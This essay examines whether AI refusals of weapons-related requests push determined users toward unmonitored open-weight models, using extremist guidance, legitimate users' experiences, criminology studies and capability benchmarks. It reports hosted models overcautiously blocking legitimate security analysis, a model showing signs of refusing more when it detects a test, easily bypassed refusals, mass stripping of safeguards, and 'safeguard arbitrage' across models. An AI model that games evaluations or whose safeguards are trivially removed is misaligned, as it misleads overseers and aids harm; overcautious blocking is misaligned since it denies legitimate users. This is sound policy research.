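Islamic State's advice to its own supporters is mostly about avoiding surveillance. *Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) analyses the first seven issues of a technology bulletin of the same name, published by the group's Khorasan branch between July 2023 and June 2025. The seventh issue compares ChatGPT, Bing AI, DeepSeek and an assistant built into a privacy-focused web browser on data storage, control over the chatbot's memory, privacy and uses, and gives an overall recommendation. It favours the browser assistant for highly sensitive questions and advises against using Bing AI and DeepSeek for anything sensitive, on the grounds that their data handling is too opaque.

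None of the headings concerns how often a chatbot refuses, so this evidence shows only the effect of concern about surveillance. That concern doesn't lead the authors to the models the displacement argument would predict. They trust DeepSeek, a foreign service from a company that publishes open weights, less than ChatGPT. The assistant they like best is still a hosted model and may well refuse as often as the others.

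Other publications give similar advice. In April 2025 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, a media house that supports Islamic State, published a guide to AI tools and their risks, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. *How ISIS is Adopting AI Vol. 2* (Marzuk and Green, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the foundation recommended a different privacy-focused assistant because of its encryption and its promise to keep no logs. Marzuk and Green, who work for a company that sells protection against this sort of misuse, call it the first AI tool that Islamic State's media had promoted, but the Khorasan bulletin had already recommended one in June. By May 2026 the Khorasan branch's magazine was warning followers that security agencies could track them through sensitive information they had typed into chatbots, according to New Kerala's *Islamic State Issues AI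 Safety Guide to Evade Surveillance by Security Agencies* (2026).

A provider that answered more questions but kept its logs would gain nothing from readers who follow this advice, because they would already have left. It is much less clear how many people follow it. An Indian intelligence official quoted by New Kerala said that Islamic State repeats these lessons because many of its operatives are careless with technology. If they all used private assistants already, its editors would hardly need to keep publishing the warning.

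### Users with nothing to hide

The clearest examples of people leaving hosted models because of refusals are legitimate users. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), quoted by The Stack, explains that the company first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes this to safeguards that couldn't distinguish an attacker from someone responding to an attack. According to Fortune (2026), the models that couldn't be used included Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

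Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own hardware with GLM-5.2, one of Z.AI's open-weight models. The refusals caused the switch, but the company also found it liked keeping the attacker's data in-house. If other users discover the same benefit, some may not return even after the hosted models stop refusing them.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, describes a similar experience in a letter to readers, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Ng's team wanted a security review of its own open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks, then refused to go further, and Anthropic's Fable 5 offered to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. Ng campaigns for open models, so the episode suited his argument. It still weakens the idea that users have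 little reason to leave if they are offered a less capable model, because Ng's team got that offer and left.

Both examples involve legitimate cybersecurity work that broad safeguards blocked by mistake. The protein designer who moved to open-weight models after OpenAI shut down a project is a similar case. Like other complaints about broad refusals, these cases are poor evidence about people whose requests really are dangerous.

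These cases do show that a competent organisation can switch models within a single project. Hugging Face has engineers and servers and runs AI models as its business, so someone working alone would find it harder. Hugging Face and Ng also had good reason to publicise their move, since complaining might get the safeguards changed, whereas a weapons seeker would keep quiet.

### Why nobody can count the people who leave

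No figures are available for how many weapons seekers hosted models have refused, or for what share of them then carried on with an unmonitored model, so the strength of the push from refusals is unknown. Providers can count refusals but often can't tell which ones went to a weapons seeker.

The share of refused users who move to unmonitored models is even harder to measure, because a provider sees only that an account has become inactive. Its owner may have downloaded a local model, opened a new account, switched to a competitor, or given up, or may have been a student who finished an essay. Suppose a provider somehow knew that it had refused 100 weapons seekers and that 60 of them never came back. The share who moved to unmonitored models could then be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. Recording more about the 40 who stayed wouldn't narrow that range.

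Other records don't settle whether refused users move to other models. Tech Against Terrorism has logged more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. Its director, Adam Hadley, told DW that the trend is clear, but the group's article reporting the count warns that prosecutions lag months or years behind events and include only the cases that led to a charge. Plots that used a hosted model are probably over-represented as well, since police can ask the provider for the conversations. Anthropic's cases have the same bias, because it can describe only people who were still using Claude for something. It found out about the virology platform's diverted requests largely because the operator had asked Claude to write the code.

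Providers could measure part of this. Anthropic, for example, could compare how many users affected by the Fable 5 classifiers stopped using Claude before and after it retrained the classifiers. That would give a decent estimate of how much refusals drive away students and biologists, but almost no information about weapons seekers, who are too few to show up in the totals. If ten users in a million were seeking weapons and all ten left, the overall departure rate would rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

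Companies could also compare banned accounts, which would reveal moves from one monitored service to another, such as those Boko Haram members described. Interviews like Juelich's are probably the best available way to study moves to local models. They work whatever model a person used, but researchers can interview only people who survive, leave the group and agree to talk, and usually get the answers a couple of years late.

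## Do blocks and surveillance deter people or only move them?

Nobody can count the refused users who move to an unmonitored model, but researchers in other fields have studied what people did after somebody closed or guarded a channel, and their results differ widely. When the US government seized the largest website for buying and selling sex, the trade moved to other sites, many of them abroad, and the FBI found it harder to trace victims. When Google and Microsoft began blocking searches for child abuse material, those searches fell by two thirds, and the missing searches didn't reappear on the foreign search engine that a researcher checked.

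A refusal makes a provider lose sight of someone only if that person would otherwise have stayed in view. Someone who gives up is no longer much of a danger. If nine weapons seekers gave up for every one who moved to a local model, strict refusals would be well worth losing one person's record. The displacement argument would be much stronger if the ratio were reversed.

### Backpage and the sites that replaced it

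In early 2018 Backpage was the largest website for commercial sex. Some of its advertisers were sex traffickers, who force or deceive adults into prostitution or sell children for sex. Federal authorities seized the site on 6 April, and five days later a new law, FOSTA, made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution.

*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office report, found that after the Backpage takedown many site owners moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe, to escape prosecution. Buyers and sellers scattered among smaller sites, none of which came to dominate the national market, and traffickers made more use of social media, dating apps and messaging services. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate victims and perpetrators. FBI officials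 explained that investigators knew Backpage well and that the company generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign owners might not, and a formal request through their governments could take months or years.

This is good evidence that closing a channel can leave investigators with less information, but it rests on officials' judgement, and investigators notice the leads they lose more readily than the crimes a closure prevents. GAO read court records, visited 27 websites and interviewed officials and outside experts. It gives no count of victims found before and after the seizure, and it couldn't separate the seizure's effect from the law's because both came in the same week. A nonprofit's data on federal prosecutions show fewer new trafficking cases involving Backpage after April 2018 and more involving other sites. But the total had been falling since 2015, largely because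 prosecutors were bringing fewer cases, so the data don't show whether trafficking itself fell.

A refusal is much milder than the seizure of Backpage, because a model that refuses one request still answers others. Craigslist is a closer match. In 2010 it was the leading site in the same trade, and it removed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general but kept the rest of its business open. GAO reports that buyers and sellers then shifted to Backpage, where investigators could still question the site's operators. The FBI's complaint came only after the government closed Backpage. The Boko Haram members who switched from one commercial chatbot to another also stayed on services that could in principle monitor them. The harm from displacement probably depends on whether the next most convenient service is monitored as well.

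People who sell sex also need buyers to be able to find them. Justice Department officials told GAO that most advertisements are on the ordinary web because sites have to connect buyers and sellers in the same area, and some of those people couldn't use the dark web, which requires special software and hides its users. A weapons seeker who asks a model on their own computer about pathogens doesn't need customers, so they could hide more completely than a trafficker.

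The replacement sites also had more spam and scams. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors this market, suggested that their operators couldn't attract or afford staff able to screen advertisements. Buyers responded by relying more on sites where customers review sellers. The trade evidently survived the move to worse sites, though nobody knows whether it shrank.

### Closed bank accounts

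Banks in many countries must watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. Some avoid this work by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers who might be risky, a practice regulators call de-risking. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, warns that closing accounts can force people into "less regulated or unregulated channels", where their payments are harder to trace. The Council of Europe's *De-risking* repeats the warning almost word for word.

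This is the displacement argument applied to banks instead of AI companies, and it comes from FATF, whose job is to keep criminals' money out of the financial system. But FATF is warning about what could happen and doesn't report a measured shift of money.

According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF warns against wholesale de-risking*, FATF's standards call for a bank to close an account when it can't reduce the risk, so long as it decides case by case. In October 2014 FATF objected to banks dropping entire classes of customer without seriously assessing the risk and how they could control it. It added that managing risk doesn't mean "zero failure". FATF later set out to write guidance for money-transfer businesses and their banks, so that legitimate customers could keep their accounts. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to answer ordinary biology questions, offer specialists trusted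 access and keep refusing requests that are clearly about weapons.

Keeping a suspect's account open is also riskier for an AI provider than for a bank, because nobody can take back an explanation after a weapons seeker has read it. The authorities can sometimes trace or freeze money after a suspicious transfer, which is one reason police occasionally ask a bank to leave a suspect's account open.

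### What a hundred crime-prevention projects found

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether blocking crime merely moves it. Some think that certain people are set on offending and will try the next house if they find a door locked. Others think that easy opportunities tempt people into crimes they would not otherwise commit, so removing those opportunities prevents some crime.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested these views against evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform the criminal. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check on side effects. Many covered several kinds of side effect, giving more than 570 checks in all. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each check was consistent with displacement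 or with its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among unprotected targets.

Signs of displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and signs of wider benefit in 27 percent. These are shares of checks, so they don't mean that a quarter of offenders moved. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two, less crime moved to neighbouring areas, on average, than was prevented.

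The usual explanation for wider benefits is that offenders hear about a crackdown and overestimate how far it reaches. Something similar could happen with chatbots if someone refused by one service assumes that the others will also refuse him, or that they share information about their users.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for police, breaks the checks down by type, and the results are less encouraging for AI. Almost half of the checks, 272, looked at whether crime had moved to another place. They found wider benefit in 37 percent of cases and displacement in 23 percent. Changing AI models is more like changing tools or methods, which Guerette and Bowers could check only 49 times, finding displacement 11 times and wider benefit six times. Without the checks on place, 300 remain, with displacement in 84 (28 percent) and wider benefit in 52 (17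 percent). The near-tie in the headline figures therefore depends on the checks on place, and physical distance hardly matters online. Even so, most checks of every type found no displacement.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak to settle the question, and a few reported side effects without giving data. The review also left out targeted police tactics, so it covers physical and procedural barriers better than it covers fear of arrest. The police guide partly fills that gap with a separate review of policing in small high-crime areas. In that review, none of the five studies that looked for displacement found much crime moving straight into the surrounding streets.

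A harder problem is that some displacement can't be seen. Offenders may move to a place that provides no data, or turn to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, and an evaluation based on recorded crime would count them as having stopped. This is a modest source of error in ordinary crime prevention, but it is central for AI because the displacement argument is about people who move to models nobody monitors.

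After Sweden introduced new identity checks for people cashing cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no corresponding rise in the crimes they considered likely substitutes. In London, the authorities closed streets in a street prostitution area and policed it intensively, and there was little sign that the women went elsewhere. Many of them had sold sex because it was an easy way to make money, and gave it up when it became harder. The outcome was very different after Backpage, although that case also involved commercial sex. The women in London would have had to find another part of the city, while online sellers could choose among many other sites. Traffickers running a business also probably had more reason to carry on than someone who wanted quick cash.

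### Searches for child abuse material

Search engines are more like chatbots, because someone types a request and the company can refuse it. In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to act against child abuse material on the web. That November both companies announced that they were removing such material from their indexes, filtering results, and showing warnings that it is illegal, with advice on where to get help.

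Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, tried to measure the effect using Google's figures on the relative popularity of search terms. Steel compiled 72 English-language terms, keeping only those for which at least three quarters of related searches were for abuse material, and tracked them from January 2011 to August 2014, with 100 terms for adult pornography as a comparison. From July 2013, searches for abuse material fell by 67 percent, while searches for adult pornography held steady.

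To find out whether the searchers had changed search engines, Steel checked how often people searched for the same terms on Yandex, a Russian search engine that hadn't introduced similar blocks. Searches there stayed flat after July 2013, which suggests that almost nobody switched to it. Yandex is much smaller than Google, so even a modest share of the missing searches would probably have produced a visible increase.

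That doesn't prove the searchers gave up. Steel points out that they could have moved to peer-to-peer networks, where users swap files directly, or to hidden sites that conceal who visits them. A year after Google's changes, the Irish Times reported that 100,000 variations of search terms triggered a warning, but that most searches for this material took place on the dark web. If that is right, Google's figures probably missed many of the most committed people from the start. Search terms also change. About a fifth of the most popular terms in 2014 were different from those in 2009, so someone who switched to a new term could look like someone who had stopped.

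Yandex also had a group of users who seem to have chosen it before Google and Microsoft acted. Americans made about 1.3 percent of its searches, but they were 33 times as likely to be looking for abuse material as their overall use of the site would predict, compared with 2.4 times for adult pornography. Because the volume didn't change when the blocks began, Steel concludes that these people had already found Yandex and kept using it. They resemble weapons seekers who go straight to a local model without ever being refused.

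The timing raises further doubt about what caused the fall. It began in July 2013, when the news broke, although the companies didn't announce their measures until November. Some of the filtering may have started earlier, since Steel dates the controls to the middle of the year. But publicity may have frightened some people before they met a block, and so may Edward Snowden's disclosures about American internet surveillance, which newspapers had begun reporting a month earlier. The comparison with Yandex can't rule out the Snowden explanation, because users of a Russian service had less reason to worry about American spies. If fear caused much of the fall, the study is better evidence about the threat of being caught than about refusals.

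The locations of the remaining searches support the same conclusion. On Google, the countries with the most remaining searches were the Czech Republic, Russia and Mexico. Search volume in the United States was 38 percent of the Czech level, and in Britain it was 21 percent, even though both countries use Google far more overall. Steel attributes the difference to laws that don't punish viewing the material or that the authorities rarely enforce.

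### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Snowden's leaks make it possible to study the effect of surveillance without blocking. In June 2013 people learned that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet traffic on a huge scale, but every Wikipedia article remained as easy to read as before. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether the news put people off reading Wikipedia articles about terrorism.

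Penney took the terrorism-related words from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor the media, and found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. These had 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney then asked 415 people, recruited online, how they felt about each topic, including how likely they would be to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so on the whole they weren't very alarmed.

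Views of the 48 articles fell by about 30 percent in June 2013. The fall was just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, which is left out because two wars in Gaza had caused enormous jumps in its readership. Views of the English Wikipedia overall also fell by 15 percent that month, so only about 10 points of the decline may be due to surveillance. The decline also lasted, since monthly views without the Hamas article had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

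The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Reading of the 30 terrorism articles that people found most sensitive fell by 26 percent. Reading of articles about infrastructure fell by 2 percent, and reading of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19 percent, or by 7 percent after a statistical correction that barely changed the terrorism figure. The extra fall in reading about terrorism is therefore between 7 and 24 percentage points. Penney also cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5 percent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms over the same period. The effect seems real but fairly small.

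Reading Wikipedia is legal, and Penney found no evidence of anyone being prosecuted for it, so these readers were reacting to a faint threat. Some may have read about the same topics elsewhere, but page views can't show that, or what happened to the few readers, if any, who were planning an attack.

Traffic to the Hamas article suggests that interest in a topic may sometimes outweigh caution about surveillance. The article had about 72,000 views in a typical month but 1.2 million in July 2014, a year after the leaks. People who badly wanted to know about the war may have read it despite their caution, or, as Penney also suggests, the war may have attracted new readers who had never worried about surveillance.

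If a provider publicises its referrals, some harmless people will probably ask fewer questions about alarming subjects. This might slightly reduce false alarms, though most would remain. Penney worries more about the harm to democracy when people avoid reading about terrorism, and a similar concern applies to people who stop asking about epidemics.

### Commitment, substitutes and the fear of capture

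The differences between these cases depend mostly on how much people want the thing, how easily they can get it another way, and how likely they think they are to get caught.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals who are blocked to look for new opportunities and learn new skills, and opportunists to give up. A casual shoplifter, for example, won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has better security. Offenders who do move tend to choose places and methods they already know. Even highly motivated offenders need time to find a new place or learn a new method, so blocking usually delays them.

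Suppose a person values each option at p × G − e − q × L, where p is the chance that the option provides what they need, G is how much they value the goal, e is the effort, q is the perceived chance of capture and L is how bad capture would be. Giving up has a value of zero.

The same refusal can deter one person and move another to a different model, depending on how much each values the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hosted model refuses, and a local model has a 30 percent chance of helping, takes 5 units of effort and carries no risk of capture. An idly curious person who values the answer at 10 units gives up, because trying the local model has an expected value of −2 (0.3 × 10 − 5). A determined person who values it at 1,000 units switches, because the expected value is 295 (0.3 × 1,000 − 5).

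Now suppose the hosted model is less strict and has a 60 percent chance of helping, but the company watches its users. Using it takes 1 unit of effort, and the determined person thinks he has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which he would count as a loss of 500. Staying is worth 499 to him (0.6 × 1,000 − 1 − 0.2 × 500), so he stays. The provider can still monitor him, but only by doubling his chance of getting what he needs. If local models improve until they also have a 60 percent chance of helping, using one is worth 595, and he leaves unless the provider becomes so lenient that the hosted model has about a 70 percent chance of helping him.

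Real people don't calculate like this, and many misjudge their chances of being caught. But the arithmetic shows a problem with refusing less to keep determined people on a hosted model. If they believe the company is watching and fear capture, they have little reason to stay unless the hosted model helps them more than an unmonitored one would. A provider could avoid this problem only with people who don't realise they are being watched, or who find the hosted model so convenient that they don't care. Islamic State's repeated warnings about chatbots suggest that such people exist.

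### Which cases resemble a weapons seeker?

The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study were mostly curious, and they most resemble the students and worried members of the public who ask a chatbot about anthrax. The study suggests that surveillance will put off a few of these people, but it provides almost no evidence about how weapons seekers would respond.

The people who stopped searching for abuse material are more relevant, because they wanted something illegal. Steel suggests that search engines are the likely starting point for people looking for the first time, so many of the missing searches may have come from people who weren't yet committed. A young man who asks a chatbot about poisons after a humiliating week is in a similar position. A firm refusal, perhaps with a warning and an offer of help, may be enough to stop him. Continuing to answer his questions in the hope of learning more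 about him would be a serious mistake if the answers turned a passing interest into a plan. An easy opportunity also seems to have mattered more than a fixed aim to many of the cheque fraudsters in Sweden and the women in London.

A determined weapons seeker is more like the traffickers who carried on after Backpage closed, or the Americans who were already on Yandex. Someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon will probably not give up because a chatbot refuses. He is likely to look for a substitute, and downloading a model is easier than moving a business abroad. The Backpage case is a fair warning about him, except that the FBI had a good record of finding the people it lost sight of, and no provider has shown a comparable record with weapons seekers.

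The comparison also fails because people who sell sex do business every day, so those who lose one site soon find out whether the next one works. A weapons seeker usually has no such feedback. He may act on an unmonitored model's wrong answers for months without noticing.

Someone who wants to kill many people and can't get help with a pathogen may turn to explosives or guns. Guerette and Bowers found signs that offenders had switched to a different crime in 36 of the 140 checks that looked for it. An attack with explosives or guns would be terrible, but the switch would remove the risk of a pandemic, and police have much more practice at detecting these crimes.

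Most weapons seekers probably fall between the impulsive young man and the fully determined planner, and nobody has measured how many are near each end. The studies are good at describing what most people do when they meet a block, and in most of the studies the majority either gave up or went somewhere the researchers couldn't track them. But the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from a few exceptional people, and all of them could easily still be looking after a 67 percent fall in searches.

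## How much help is lost by moving to an unmonitored model?

A weapons seeker who keeps looking after a refusal will probably find another model, and the effect of the refusal then depends on how good that model is. Suppose he has a 1 percent chance of success without any AI and a 5 percent chance with full help from the best hosted model. If the substitute gives him a 4 percent chance, the refusal has lowered his chance by one percentage point, and the provider can no longer monitor him. If the substitute gives him a 1.5 percent chance, the refusal has lowered it by 3.5 points, and refusing would protect people even if every refused user switched to the substitute.

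### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by looking up when a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026 with an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

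The lag varies a lot. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, then grew by a day each day because nobody published anything better. The previous version, Kimi K3, started out 95 days behind.

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but an average can understate the lag in a particular field. Epoch put it at six to seven months for hacking in October, and at about seven months on a test of reading photos of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar British government estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

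### The gap in biology

No evaluator seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how far unmonitored models lag behind closed ones in biology, although the closed models are well documented. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 percent for OpenAI's latest flagship on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. SecureBio ran the test with OpenAI's biology classifiers off and left out any questions the model refused, so the score measures the model's ability rather than the help a member of the public would get from it.

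GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on that test but scored lower on two others, and SecureBio calls the changes mixed. If the best closed models are now improving slowly in biology, open-weight models have a better chance of catching up.

There is much less evidence on the open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, examined Kimi K3 together, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking. Neither body appears to have published a biology test of K3 or K3.1 Pro.

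*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post, describes an informal comparison in which Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a harmless question about preparing clinical samples and graded several models' reports. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model each got 85 percent at their highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 got 75 percent, as did Kimi K3 at a lower setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person can't establish a ranking, but the result would be surprising if open-weight models were far behind on this kind of work.

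A model can also trail the leaders and still be good enough to do harm. An open-weight model that scored 15 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test would still score more than twice the expert baseline. This has already happened in hacking. According to Epoch AI, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the model six to seven months behind, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

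### A lead that runs out

When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5, it argued that the model's capabilities weren't available elsewhere. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how long that remained true, but only for general ability. They imply that Fable 5 was available by 9 June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on 4 November, 148 days later. It is unknown whether K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5 in biology.

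Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by then, so the best closed model never lost its lead. But the help someone needs to make a particular weapon stays about the same as models improve. Once an open-weight model can provide that help, refusals by hosted models no longer keep it from anyone who can run that model, however far ahead the newest hosted model is.

Someone who wanted Fable 5's help in June and planned to act within three months would not have had an equally capable open-weight model in time. Someone with a year-long project would have had one after five months, with seven months left. The delay may still be valuable, but only if governments use it to tighten checks on DNA orders.

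No one can undo the release either. 10a Labs (2026) found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that copies of safety-stripped models survive on other accounts and sites after the original disappears. One account responsible for 936 such copies has disappeared from Hugging Face since the group collected its data, but the data also included thousands of copies from other accounts.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can correct a mistake in the model. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the classifiers off, refused only 2.1 percent of the plainly dangerous requests in a test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, the correction would have reached only people who chose to download it.

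Developers can make the protection last longer by weakening the dangerous ability, which is harder to reverse than a refusal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking skills before publishing the weights. Doing the same for dangerous biology skills would widen the gap in biology even if the general gap stayed at three months. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data makes open-weight models harder to misuse, but it describes the available techniques as immature.

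### Do open-weight models refuse too?

On SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, the most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, while even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Refusal rates matter here because a substitute that also refuses is of little use to a weapons seeker.

Much of the difference comes from software that runs outside the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that when Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusals changed from replies written by the model to blocks by a separate filter. Such a filter runs on the provider's servers, and a person who downloads a model doesn't have to install one.

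BioTIER records only whether a model refuses, so a small, old model that answers every dangerous prompt badly looks as permissive as a strong one that answers them well. The result therefore shows that open-weight models will answer dangerous prompts, but gives little evidence of how useful their answers are. SecureBio plans to score the quality of the answers later.

It also dates from the middle of 2026, and newer open-weight models may be stricter. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests but that its refusals are easy to undo. Kimi K3's refusal test results also need some caution. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports signs of test awareness in more than a quarter of the model's attempts at BioSecBench-Refusal, nearly eight times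 the rate of any other model. If Kimi K3 refuses more when it detects a test, it would probably refuse less in ordinary use.

Hosted models also differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a person collects from several models what no single one would provide. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent between early October and early November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5's stayed near 99 percent. Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a common minimum standard, which would close off the easiest substitutes, those that need no download.

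### Thousands of stripped models

People who want an open-weight model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for safety-stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and counted 3,471 originals. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory to run, and 547 blends of stripped models with others. These figures are approximate because they count repositories rather than distinct models, and because 10a Labs used a language model to sort them. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) proposes a way to make open-weight models harder to strip, but it can protect only models that developers haven't published yet.

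The supply of models stripped of their refusals is growing faster. Until November 2025, stripping a model took some knowledge of its internal workings, and producers published about 89 new stripped models a month. After a free tool automated the job, they published about 338 a month.

Most applications built on models stripped of their safeguards have little to do with weapons. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and none of the main categories concerned biology. 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, including some for hacking and fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

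The size of the models matters more than their number. Of the repositories, 41 percent held models with three to eight billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Models of this size are the easiest to run on laptops and consumer graphics cards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, several hundred times larger. So the models that are easiest to run in private are usually not the ones that are three months behind.

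### What it takes to switch

Hardware is the first obstacle. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights would fill about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good consumer graphics card holds, so a person working at home needs a much smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that still holds, someone using his own computer is up to a year behind the best models, compared with about three months for someone who can run the largest open-weight model.

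Renting access to a model avoids the hardware problem cheaply. The whole comparison that Quick graded cost $4.59, because the researcher sent the question to models running on other companies' machines. But the companies hosting those models may monitor their use. To use the largest models unmonitored, a weapons seeker would have to rent machines and install the model on them, which costs far more and takes some technical skill.

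Inconvenience seems to limit the use of stripped models more than supply does. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool appeared and coincided with improvements in software that makes local models easy to install. As installation gets easier, switching will take less skill.

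Reliability is harder to fix, especially for an amateur, who would miss many of the mistakes that an experienced scientist would notice.

### Does laboratory skill matter more than the model?

Some biologists think the choice of model makes little difference because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. A model can explain a procedure, but it can't give the user manual skill or teach him to recognize a healthy cell culture. If these biologists are right, a novice would fail with either the best hosted model or an unmonitored substitute.

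The best recent evidence comes from a 2025 randomised trial by the research group Active Site. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on hands-on tasks modelled on producing a virus, using either AI models or the internet alone. Overall success rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups. This supports the sceptics, although Marshall and colleagues point out that so many people failed in both groups that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. They also note signs that AI helped with some of the intermediate steps.

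Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find where they had gone wrong. One task required people to choose the right materials and method before doing any bench work. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 60 requested materials, and in the original analysis 56 of them were counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

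But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the bench, or 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count. The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions, which novices tend to ask, much better.

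The sceptics still have a good case. Seventeen of the 29 people who had made the right choices failed anyway. The other participants would probably have had a success rate below 41 percent, since people who picked the right materials were presumably more capable to begin with. This was also a single task. If a project had five steps that were each as hard, and nobody could try again, about 1 percent of novices would finish it (0.41⁵ ≈ 0.012). But people can usually try again, and a model could help them work out what went wrong.

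The models in the trial are also out of date, and open-weight models have caught up with them. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The margins are small, but a weapons seeker with enough computing power can now run a model roughly as good as anything the participants could have used, and K3.1 Pro is better still. Nobody has published a comparable trial with current models, and a high benchmark score can't replace one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real danger.

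If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a refusal denies a novice little help, but being unable to monitor him also does little harm, because he would probably fail with any model. If bad advice is the main obstacle, the quality of the unmonitored model he switches to matters a great deal.

### Novices and scientists

On the second view, a novice loses the most by moving. He needs a model that can interpret a muddled question, identify what he has left out and stay accurate over weeks of troubleshooting. The small models he can run at home are likely to be worst at these tasks, and he is the least able to set up a large one. A strict refusal therefore probably still deprives him of a good deal of help, even if he switches immediately.

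A trained scientist can word a question precisely, check the answer and do the bench work without instruction. The influenza researcher Anthropic found got mostly clerical help from its weakest models, and a substitute model a few months or even a year behind could give the same kind of help. Such a scientist loses little in routine work when a model refuses, but may still need the strongest model to do something no scientist has done before.

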